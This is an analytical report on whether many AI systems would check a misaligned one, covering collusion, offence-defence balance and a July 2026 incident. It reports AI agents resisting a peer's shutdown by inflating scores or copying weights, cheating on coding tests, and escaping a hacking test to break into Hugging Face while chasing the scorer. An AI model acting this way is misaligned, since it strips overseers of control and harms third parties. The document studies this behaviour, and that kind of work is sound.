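He relies more on keeping people in charge of most AI. He writes that people must direct the "significant majority of intelligence", and proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing most of it to people's own goals. But people could direct most of the computing power and still not direct most of the intelligence if self-improving systems were a hundred times as efficient. With 90% of the world's computing power, people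 would have 0.9 units of effective capacity, while self-improving systems with the other 10% would have 10.

The plan can work only if people's agents get the improvements promptly. They might, since companies would want to sell better agents. But then a self-improving system would have helped design the agents meant to check it, and they could inherit a fault in its aims.

Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI would pursue its own goals, which he does not consider harmful as long as the balance favours people. He wants laboratories to monitor its objectives and coordinate if they see signs of harm. That would presumably mean slowing self-improvement down, and by his own account a laboratory that does this alone falls behind. His hundredfold gain is hypothetical, and real gains may come slowly enough for rivals to keep up. If so, the slow pace preserves the balance, and his plan for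 dividing the computing adds little.

### The model a laboratory keeps to itself

The lag figures lend some support to Zuckerberg's claim that the most dangerous course is for a leading laboratory to keep its powerful models to itself. However, they compare only models that outsiders can test, so they can miss part of a laboratory's lead. If a laboratory uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and open models take another four months to match it, the real lag is eight months. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before their public models did. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind April's jumps in hacking ability, only to selected organisations, so the problem is not purely hypothetical. A private model could also help its developer build the next one, so the hidden lead might grow.

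Publishing a powerful model's weights is a check on laboratory managers who would abuse it, because other people then have the same system. It helps less if the model itself is misaligned, because every copy has the same fault, and rivals that distil the model may pick up the fault as well. The best check on a misaligned leading model is a separately trained model of about the same strength, and publishing the leading model's weights does not produce one.

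A laboratory can let outsiders test a model without either keeping it secret or releasing copies that anyone can keep. Zuckerberg's proposal to share unfinished models with the government would also make it harder for a laboratory to build a secret lead.

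## Whether well-behaved AI systems would act against misaligned ones

Even if several laboratories of similar strength each train their own model and most of the models turn out well-behaved, the balance-of-power argument still needs the well-behaved ones to notice a misaligned system and act against it. Advocates tend to assume this third premise without arguing for it.

An aligned agent may have neither the information nor the instructions to look for a rogue system, and it usually lacks the authority to act against one. For example, a shop's ordering agent may get odd messages from a supplier's agent, but it can't read the supplier's logs and has no permission to attack anyone's servers. Giving every agent that permission would be dangerous, because an agent could mistake a harmless system for a rogue one and attack it, as a rogue would.

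Loyalty to one person can also harm others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated assistants that helped one user while a bystander shared the same space. In 27% to 96% of the simulated environments, the bystander ended up less able to act, although the assistant was not trying to harm them. The result depended heavily on the assistant's objective and capability.

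Agents may also fail to notice trouble because they take each other's word, and a misaligned system would not need much skill to deceive agents that do this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports no case in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against a source. In one run, the lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them.

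### Who pays for the watch

Watching for rogue systems costs money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a rogue system would cost each of 100 companies $1 million, and any one of them could stop it by spending $5 million. If one acted, the companies together would be $95 million better off, but the one that acted would be $4 million worse off, so none does. This is the *free-rider problem*. An obedient agent doesn't solve it, because it serves its owner's interests and so will free-ride on the owner's behalf.

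Making defence cheaper doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. If stopping the system costs $500,000 and the attack would cost each company $1 million, a company would rather pay than let the attack happen, but it would prefer that another company paid. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n companies can't consult each other and each stays idle with probability q. Acting and waiting have the same expected cost when q^(n − 1) = 0.5. In this model, the chance that nobody acts is q^n, which rises with the number of companies, from 25% for two to almost 50% for 100.

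Real companies can consult each other, and they can hire a security firm or ask a government to act against misaligned AI systems. The protection then comes from that firm or government, and having many owners of AI helps mainly by spreading the cost. Alternatively, developers could train models to report misconduct whether or not their owners benefit from the reports.

### What models do about each other

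Some models already seem inclined to report misbehavior by other AI agents. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested seven models in 420 teams of three agents, with each team running on a single model. Each agent got a coding task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so an honest solution could not pass them all. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. Nobody told the agents to report cheating, but about 30% mentioned it in their final reports. The rate was 87–97% for the two Claude models and between 0% and 20% for the other five.

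The scripted agent had confessed, so the models didn't have to detect its misconduct themselves, and a rogue system would presumably be less open. On the other hand, rigging a test is a minor offence, and models might report a serious one more often. The gap between developers seems more informative than the average. If it holds up elsewhere, the number of AI systems that would report misconduct depends on which developers' models people run, and adding models from other developers may add very few.

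Many of the potential informants were also cheating. When the fourth member was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The confession raised this to 66.2%, while a message from an honest peer had a larger effect, lowering it to 55.7%. Neither message changed the behavior of models that always cheated or never did.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave agents a formal way to report each other. They put equal numbers of good and bad agents into three simulations: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. They made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model on unrelated material, such as insecure code. Any report permanently removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, these fine-tuned agents filed false reports against their competitors, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

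In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because a competitor who overfishes depletes everyone's stock, so even a selfish agent gains by exposing the real culprits. This result is probably the best experimental support for the hope that misaligned systems will police one another, but it covers only misconduct that hurts the informer. It also depends on instructions, since agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more false reports in the fishery than the fine-tuned ones had.

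Ye and Steinhardt's best mechanism keeps a record of each agent's reliability and penalises repeated false reports more and more heavily. It removed bad agents at the same rate as the simple rule but removed half as many good ones. However, someone has to run such a mechanism and judge which reports are true.

### Models that protect other models

Acting against a misaligned system may mean helping to shut it down, and models sometimes resist doing so. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers in situations where doing an assigned job honestly would lead to another model's shutdown. In one, the tested model had to grade a peer's financial results, and the peer's losses warranted a C, which would trigger its shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the peer without being asked. They inflated its scores, disabled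 the shutdown process or copied its weights to another server, at rates of up to 99%. They did this most for peers with a record of cooperation, but also for peers they recognised as uncooperative.

Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity would weaken the third premise, because well-behaved systems would then side with misaligned ones.

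An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), offers evidence against the idea that models protect each other out of solidarity. It retested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team also got different results when it ran that model again. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job. Across four models, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the AI peer and the human. The models are apparently reluctant to harm whoever they are dealing with, AI or human, and that reluctance would still make them less effective at guarding against misaligned systems.

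More reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less. In OLMo, a small open model, later stages of training barely changed the total amount of misbehaviour, but copying weights became rarer and behaving well only under observation became more common.

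In most of these scenarios, the peer's offence was doing poor work. A model that spares an underperforming peer might still report one that was hacking into a hospital. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether models favour others from their own lineage. The comparison with humans is evidence against a special loyalty to AI, but a proper test would vary only whether the peer came from the same lineage.

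### Rivalry, tacit coordination and collusion

Even if well-behaved AI systems cannot be relied on to act against misaligned ones, misaligned systems might still hinder each other, depending on how they relate to one another.

*Rivalry* means that each system gains when the others lose. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that knew the true values of several targets and had to report them to a second agent, which chose first. On average, 56.2% of the first agent's reports were false, and the second agent took the overrated targets. The false accusations in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation are another example of rivalry. Neither case helped outsiders much. Rivals protect people only if they weaken each other without doing unacceptable harm to everyone else, or reveal each other's misbehavior to someone who can intervene.

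In *tacit coordination*, systems support each other's aims without any agreement. Ye and Steinhardt cite research in which pricing agents competing for profit settled on prices high enough to harm consumers. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* considers why many AI systems might in effect coordinate and fail at the same time. A visible crisis could cause this. If several misaligned systems are behaving well only because people could stop them, anything that weakens human control gives all of them a reason to act at once. Cutting off their communications would not prevent this, because they could do it without communicating.

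*Explicit collusion* requires communication and some form of agreement. In an experiment in *Colosseum* (2026), two ordinary agents in a larger group were given a private channel, with no suggestion that they should conspire. Measures of collusion based on both their actions and their messages differed from those in a group without the channel. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

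The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), divides the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Training agents to better understand and accommodate each other should reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it would probably make collusion easier.

### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion among AI systems by design. He made this case in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, again in 2022, and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He wants to get trustworthy answers from a set of very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some systems propose plans, others look for flaws in those plans, and people choose among the plans.

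Suppose one system proposes a plan with a hidden danger and ten others review it. The danger stays hidden only if all ten go along with the deception. If each independently has an 80% chance of going along, the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the reviewers are copies that always behave alike, that chance is 80%.

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it fragile. The last column of the table is about whether diffusion alone would create the second six, which Drexler's list doesn't cover.

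| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is fragile with | Does diffusion alone provide the fragile version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Yes |
| Effect of a defector | A scheme that survives defection | A scheme that one defector ruins | No, it depends on the scheme |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Only with separate training |
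| Communication | Free contact between any pair | A few limited channels | No, agents on the internet can reach each other |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visibility | No, long-running agents meet repeatedly |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Actors lack the relevant facts | No, and published weights make models easier to study |

Drexler's conditions therefore support a review system built by a laboratory or government, rather than a world full of competing agents. The builder of a review system can choose different models, restrict what information passes between them and start each problem afresh, but nobody can impose those limits on millions of agents with different owners. Spreading advanced AI among many actors could still provide separately trained models for review systems to use.

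### The bargaining objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has given Drexler the standard reply. He thinks it is hubris to expect people to keep twenty much smarter systems working against each other if all twenty can do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. The systems may find a strategy that the designers missed.

In his view, each system can model how the others reason and can cooperate with those it expects to reciprocate, even if they don't like each other or want the same things. People can't predict an AI's reasoning well enough to join such a deal. If they could, he argues, they could bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need twenty.

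Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what people would do with them before someone built stronger ones. Drexler proposes using them to design defences and test those defences against simulated attacks, so that later systems face a world that is already hard to overturn. Yudkowsky also objects to making AI systems spy on one another at all, because the work teaches them to think about deception and other minds.

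Drexler denies that his argument requires limits on intelligence. He claims that collusion is fragile "under conditions that are quite natural to implement", and that anyone who dismisses the approach must show that collusion would defeat every such arrangement. The logic seems right, but it is less comforting as a guide to safety, because a builder has to get one particular arrangement right and may not learn of a mistake in time.

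The dispute depends largely on whether AI systems will be much better than people at predicting each other and keeping bargains. Today's agents, which don't check whether a colleague has opened a web page, seem bad at both conspiring with and monitoring each other. Both abilities will probably improve with general capability, but the experiments don't show which will improve faster.

### Different aims are not opposite aims

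Two misaligned systems may want the world's resources for incompatible purposes and still both gain from weaker human control, since neither gets much while people are in charge. They are bound to oppose each other only if every gain for one is a loss for the other. Otherwise they may prefer to end human control first and then divide the resources, or even toss a coin for them.

Suppose a group of misaligned systems has a 30% chance of ending human control, and all of them will be shut down if they fail. Each system values an outcome by the share of the world's resources that is used for its aim.

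- Two systems with different aims that agree to split everything equally can each expect 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.15.
- Ten systems with ten different aims can each expect 0.03.
- Ten systems with the same aim can each expect 0.30, because none of them cares which copy wins.

A system that exposes the plot instead gets whatever people offer it for doing so. When the plotters have more aims among them, each stands to gain less, so a smaller reward is enough to win one over. Three per cent of the world's resources is still an extravagant bribe, but a system that wants little, or doubts the plot will succeed, would accept much less. Copies of the same model have the least reason to betray each other.

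The example assumes that the plotters trust each other to share. A weak system might reasonably expect a stronger partner to turn on it once people were no longer an obstacle, and so might side with people for protection.

Alexander explored this middle ground in *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023), based on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and others. CCF is the compute-centric framework, a forecast in which AI advances quickly but continuously, so no single model gets far ahead and people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants. Kokotajlo expected these AIs to split into factions by base model. If customers adapt a model mainly by prompting it, all its instances keep roughly the values from its original training, so three to ten big developers would produce three to ten factions. These factions might make treaties that leave people out. Deeper fine-tuning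 for each job might produce smaller and more varied factions, giving people more chance to take part in the negotiations. But Kokotajlo wasn't very enthusiastic about promoting variety of values as a safety project, because it would help only if a long chain of assumptions held.

AI factions could also find people useful. Alexander compares humans' position with that of Native Americans, whose rights are protected partly because other minorities fear being the next to lose theirs. AI factions worried about their own standing might defend human rights for the same reason, unless people were so obviously different that excluding them set no precedent. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that misaligned AIs with varied values would keep something like the existing system of capitalism and democracy.

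Alexander also describes an amnesty, in which a government or company rewards any misaligned AI that turns itself in. A system that could take over the world alone would refuse, but one that could at best join a faction might accept. Researchers could then question it about its aims, trace what went wrong in training and recall other copies of the same model. Kokotajlo mainly worried that people would not keep their side of the bargain. AIs have no legal rights they could use to enforce a contract, and a frightened public might not tolerate a confessed misaligned system continuing to exist in a data centre. He therefore thought one of the most useful steps would be for someone important to set up a framework guaranteeing the deal in advance.

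## Attack and defence at similar capability

The fourth premise is that well-behaved AI systems that notice a misaligned one and act against it can defeat it at similar capability. Whether they can depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning the resources a defender needs to cancel what an attacker gains from a given amount. The balance also largely determines how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. Misaligned systems may need most of the world's AI resources if defence takes few resources, but one such system may be enough if attack takes very few.

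### Why the balance changes with scale

Military theorists often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, so an attacker who spends $6 million might not beat a defender who has spent $2 million.

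Suppose there are 100 power stations. Securing a station completely takes one unit of effort, and so does breaking into an unsecured one. The attacker has one unit and the defender has ten. The defender secures ten stations, and the attacker breaks into one of the other ninety. The defender loses despite having ten times the resources because it has to protect every station, while the attacker needs only one. If both sides' resources then grow tenfold, the ratio between them stays the same, but the defender can secure all 100 stations and the attacker can't break into any.

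Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Maginot Line as an example. France fortified part of its eastern border but not the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have been better placed if both countries had spent twice as much.

Their model of hacking has the same pattern. A *zero-day* is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let each unit of effort find one flaw at random. An attacker who spends A units against a defender who spends D can then expect to hold

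A × (N − D) / N

zero-days, provided neither side spends more than N. The attacker finds A flaws, and (N − D)/N is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws and equal spending, the attacker expects 9 zero-days if each side spends 10 units, 25 if each spends 50, 9 again at 90 and none at 100. Greater investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A tenfold advantage in resources makes the peak much lower but doesn't remove it, since an attacker who spends 5 units against a defender's 50 still expects 2.5 zero-days.

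Better AI acts like a bigger budget for both sides, so the model allows for a dangerous middle period even if defenders eventually gain the advantage. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute has a similar worry about Zuckerberg's plan. He thinks the world might have to go through "cyber and other security carnage" before reaching an equilibrium, and might never recover. The model can't be used to predict how long such a period would last, or to tell whether today's software is before or after the peak.

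The defender's later advantage also requires that it can eventually cover everything the attacker might use. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this may be possible against swarms of drones but probably isn't against missiles.

### Software, where defenders can repair the flaw

Software suits defenders fairly well. If both sides find the same flaw, the defender can repair it. Defenders also have lawful access to their own systems, so they can read the source code, inspect the logs and install changes, while an intruder has to work from outside and avoid notice. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Swire's contrast between open-source software and military secrets. He thought publishing code helps defenders more than hackers because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers fix the ones they learn about, whereas an army gains nothing comparable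 by publishing the location of its land mines.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued earlier that searching for flaws hardly helps defenders, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaws and so each repair removes something the attacker would probably never have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a similar result when spending is low. A defender who has found 10 of 100 flaws has made only a tenth of the attacker's discoveries useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the most sophisticated study of the question supports Rescorla, though not conclusively.

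AI may weaken Rescorla's argument, because separate automated tools could find the same flaws more often than separate people do. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same open-weight model and find flaws in the same order. A defender who searches first, and as hard as the attacker, then leaves the attacker with no zero-days. Similarity between models therefore makes attacks easier to anticipate, even though it also makes shared faults dangerous. A rogue system from an unfamiliar model family would be harder to anticipate, which gives defenders a reason to search with every strong model they can get.

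However, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, whereas companies write new software all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage if tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Zuckerberg expects this to happen. In the essay Meta published in August, he predicts that superintelligence will make most of the world's code "verifiably secure".

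The model also assumes that a flaw is fixed once someone finds it. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a counterexample in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which software can use to check that nobody has altered the file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag in cyber defence, adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

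A hospital that never installs updates gains nothing from repairs to its software, and may be worse off, because each published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. AI could therefore make well-run organisations safer and those that fall behind on updates less safe. A bank's own defences matter most against a criminal who wants that particular bank's money, but a rogue AI that only needs computers to run on can choose the organisations that have fallen behind.

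### Biology, where defence can take years

In July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the open letter on open weights in a statement that Anthropic published. He doubts that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. He worries that capable models could let someone quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials. Defence, he writes, would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", as it was under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce Covid-19 vaccines.

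Time limits the defender more than intelligence does. If infections double every five days and nobody changes their behaviour, 100 infections become about 100 million in 100 days. If a vaccine takes one month to design and eleven months to test, manufacture and distribute, an AI that could design it in an hour would cut the wait from twelve months to eleven. An attacker also faces slow physical steps, because somebody has to do laboratory work that can easily fail. Amodei's argument depends on AI making those steps quick, which is harder to establish than the slowness of vaccines.

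Having the better model may not be enough to defend against an attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such an important claim, but Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that there is no general reason to expect attack and defence to be equally difficult. He cites a mousepox virus that researchers accidentally engineered in the 2000s, which killed even vaccinated mice.

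Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a model helps attackers or defenders. Such tests can show how much a model would help an attacker, and perhaps how much it would speed up vaccine design. But they can't measure how fast factories and regulators would respond, so they leave out much of what defence depends on.

Wroe writes that Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his balance-of-power strategy, and that a strategy that needs an exemption for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for the others. Wroe seems to be responding to Zuckerberg's op-ed *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published on 28 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's description of the op-ed gives some support to Wroe's claim. According to the Examiner, Zuckerberg proposes broad access to AI as the answer to cyberattacks, but asks governments and institutions to coordinate on responsible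 deployment to address biological and other risks.

Zuckerberg's longer essay of 10 August includes bioterrorism among the threats for which the "general pattern" is that defenders need more power and resources than attackers, so it does not exempt biology. He then asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk, because few precedents show how likely it is. He says laboratories should continue reducing these risks in their models, and governments should control harmful materials and approve new cures faster. Wroe's claim is therefore too strong for Zuckerberg's full position. But Wroe is right that Zuckerberg treats biology differently, since none of these measures relies on ordinary people's agents checking one another.

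Zuckerberg also notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for such examples is reasonable for a poison, which harms only the people it reaches, but the first harmful example of a contagious virus could be a pandemic.

### Barak's case for defence

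Barak makes the strongest argument for the defence. He claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He writes that such a country might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because others are far stronger.

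He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it between attackers, defenders and neutral commercial uses. Intelligence makes both sides more effective, so if defenders have much more of it, they should be able to keep order roughly as they do now. He accepts that intelligence may not help attackers and defenders equally, but expects the difference to be limited. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

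Defenders may have advantages besides computing power. They have lawful access to infrastructure, and they could get the best models months before anyone else. A rogue system would probably have to steal or rent its computers and hide what it was doing. These are good reasons for optimism, but they apply to defenders who are better equipped than the attacker. Barak doesn't claim the fourth premise, that defence can succeed at similar capability. In a reply to a reader, he says that misaligned systems must be "completely dominated", as North Korea is by the United States and Russia is not. His argument therefore depends heavily on the earlier premises to establish that dominance.

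Barak's three-way division also shows that a large majority of harmless computing could be misleading. If attackers have 1% of the world's computing power, defenders 2% and businesses doing something else 97%, then 99% of it is harmless, but defenders have only a two-to-one advantage. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power always spent on safety. The power-station example also complicates his argument, because the same ten-to-one ratio led to defeat at one scale and complete protection at another.

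The same reader objected that superintelligent systems might produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal inventions, and that aligned systems would have to find a defence against every one in time. If there were ten such inventions, each with an independent 5% chance of defeating the defenders, the risk that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. Barak answered that this treats attack as infinitely easier than defence. The reader denied this, giving the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Deflecting it would have taken a finite effort, but far more than anyone could have managed at the time.

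The reader seems right that a finite cost can still be unaffordable, but the list of ten inventions leaves out the progress defenders would make over the same five years. Barak expects that if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. He therefore rejects Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which quickly imposed harsh restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. How much an early discovery helps depends on the technology. A month's warning might be enough to repair software, but would be too short to manufacture a vaccine for everyone.

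### Giving defenders a head start

People can try to shift the balance between attack and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side currently has the advantage is probably less useful than developing technology and policy that favour defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader programme of this kind in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His programme, *defensive acceleration* or d/acc, would speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as indoor air cleaning and software that can be mathematically proven secure.

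An air filter works whether a virus came from a terrorist, a rogue AI or nature, even if the defenders' own AI is unreliable. Balance-of-power arguments tend to leave out this advantage of some defensive measures. Filters also avoid the need to prepare for each pathogen separately, because many airborne diseases spread through the same indoor air. Other tools are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that software for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors find and exploit them.

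In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the related idea of an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She expects falling costs to spread the capability eventually, so she wants society to use that time to prepare. For hacking, the capability lag suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months. That may be long enough to fix well-maintained software, but many hospitals and factories won't replace old systems that quickly. If biology had a buffer of similar length, any defence that takes years would have to begin before the dangerous capability appeared.

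Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak apply this thinking to cybersecurity by giving selected defenders hacking capabilities that the companies restrict for everyone else. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why this could work. With 100 flaws and 50 units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 25 zero-days. If early access lets defenders put in 90 units before the attacker finishes its 50, the attacker expects only five. The benefit depends on who gets access, as the case of Hugging Face suggests, and on how many repairs reach users before the attacker finishes. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of success.

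These programmes carry a further risk, because a misaligned model with early access to important code could hide the flaws it finds or suggest bad repairs. Mythos 5, from the same series as the model in Project Glasswing, took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking exercise. That is a good reason to check repairs with a separately trained model, though it doesn't show that either model would sabotage its users.

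### An attacker nobody can arrest

Much of the defence against human attackers works before any attack begins. INSS's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* lists measures against people who try to make biological weapons, including export controls, sanctions and intelligence operations to intercept materials and equipment. These make an attack more costly and risky. Most of the ninety unprotected power stations would still be safe from most people, who either don't want to attack them or are afraid of prison.

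A rogue AI has no body to imprison. Deleting one copy may do it little harm if others are still running, and sanctions work only if it has something a government can take away. Defenders may therefore have to block attacks that fear of punishment would have deterred a human from making, and the balance between attack and defence would have to favour them more to give the same protection.

Controls on materials could still work against an AI that has to rely on people for physical tasks. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens, even though it had people and premises. A rogue AI might have the skill for laboratory work but still need to hire or deceive people to do it, and the police can arrest those people.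 It would need far less help with hacking, most of which it can do itself.

People might also be able to deter a rogue AI directly. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories it needs, it has a reason not to bring society down. Barak observes that the attacks on Pearl Harbor, on the United States in September 2001 and on Israel in October 2023 mostly failed to advance the attackers' aims, and that the attackers might not have gone ahead if they had calculated better. A very intelligent rogue AI would presumably hold back from attacks it expected to lose. But it could wait until it expected to win, so a long period without attacks would be weak evidence that the defences were good enough.

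## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Hugging Face used another developer's AI to investigate, which makes the incident the closest thing so far to a test of the balance-of-power argument. Supporters of open weights cite it as a success, but it also provides some of the better evidence against their position.

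### From a hacking test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each one had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum ability, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It intended the agents to work in isolation from each other and from the internet.

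Problems had begun in May, during training, when agents with tasks they couldn't complete started leaving each other notes on an internal server, and some found a way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

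The agents had a new message board by the end of the next day. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet, and on Saturday 11 July agents got into the company's servers. Over the weekend they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and code. Hugging Face locked them out on Monday and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

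A week after the lock-out, OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. An alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and was told that it already had. The two companies found other matches between their investigations, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

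### The defender's account

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI helped the company detect and investigate the attack. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, flagged the intrusion. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 logged events to work out what the attackers had reached and which of their actions were decoys. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

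Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with frontier models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines, so this analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. It advises other defenders to choose and prepare such a model before they need one. But it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it is sharing the problem with the providers.

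*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face credits open models, particularly GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of the material the agents had encrypted.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis and doesn't name the model it used for monitoring. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", which is roughly the conclusion that Hugging Face had disclaimed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his company work "without asking anyone's permission".

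### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

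The investigators found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the test's scorer worked. When OpenAI first disclosed its role, it had said the models wanted the solutions to the test. But the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they got the flags. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 and judged it the main motive in about 60. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents got their flags, so the attack gained them nothing and they could have handed in the flags on the first day.

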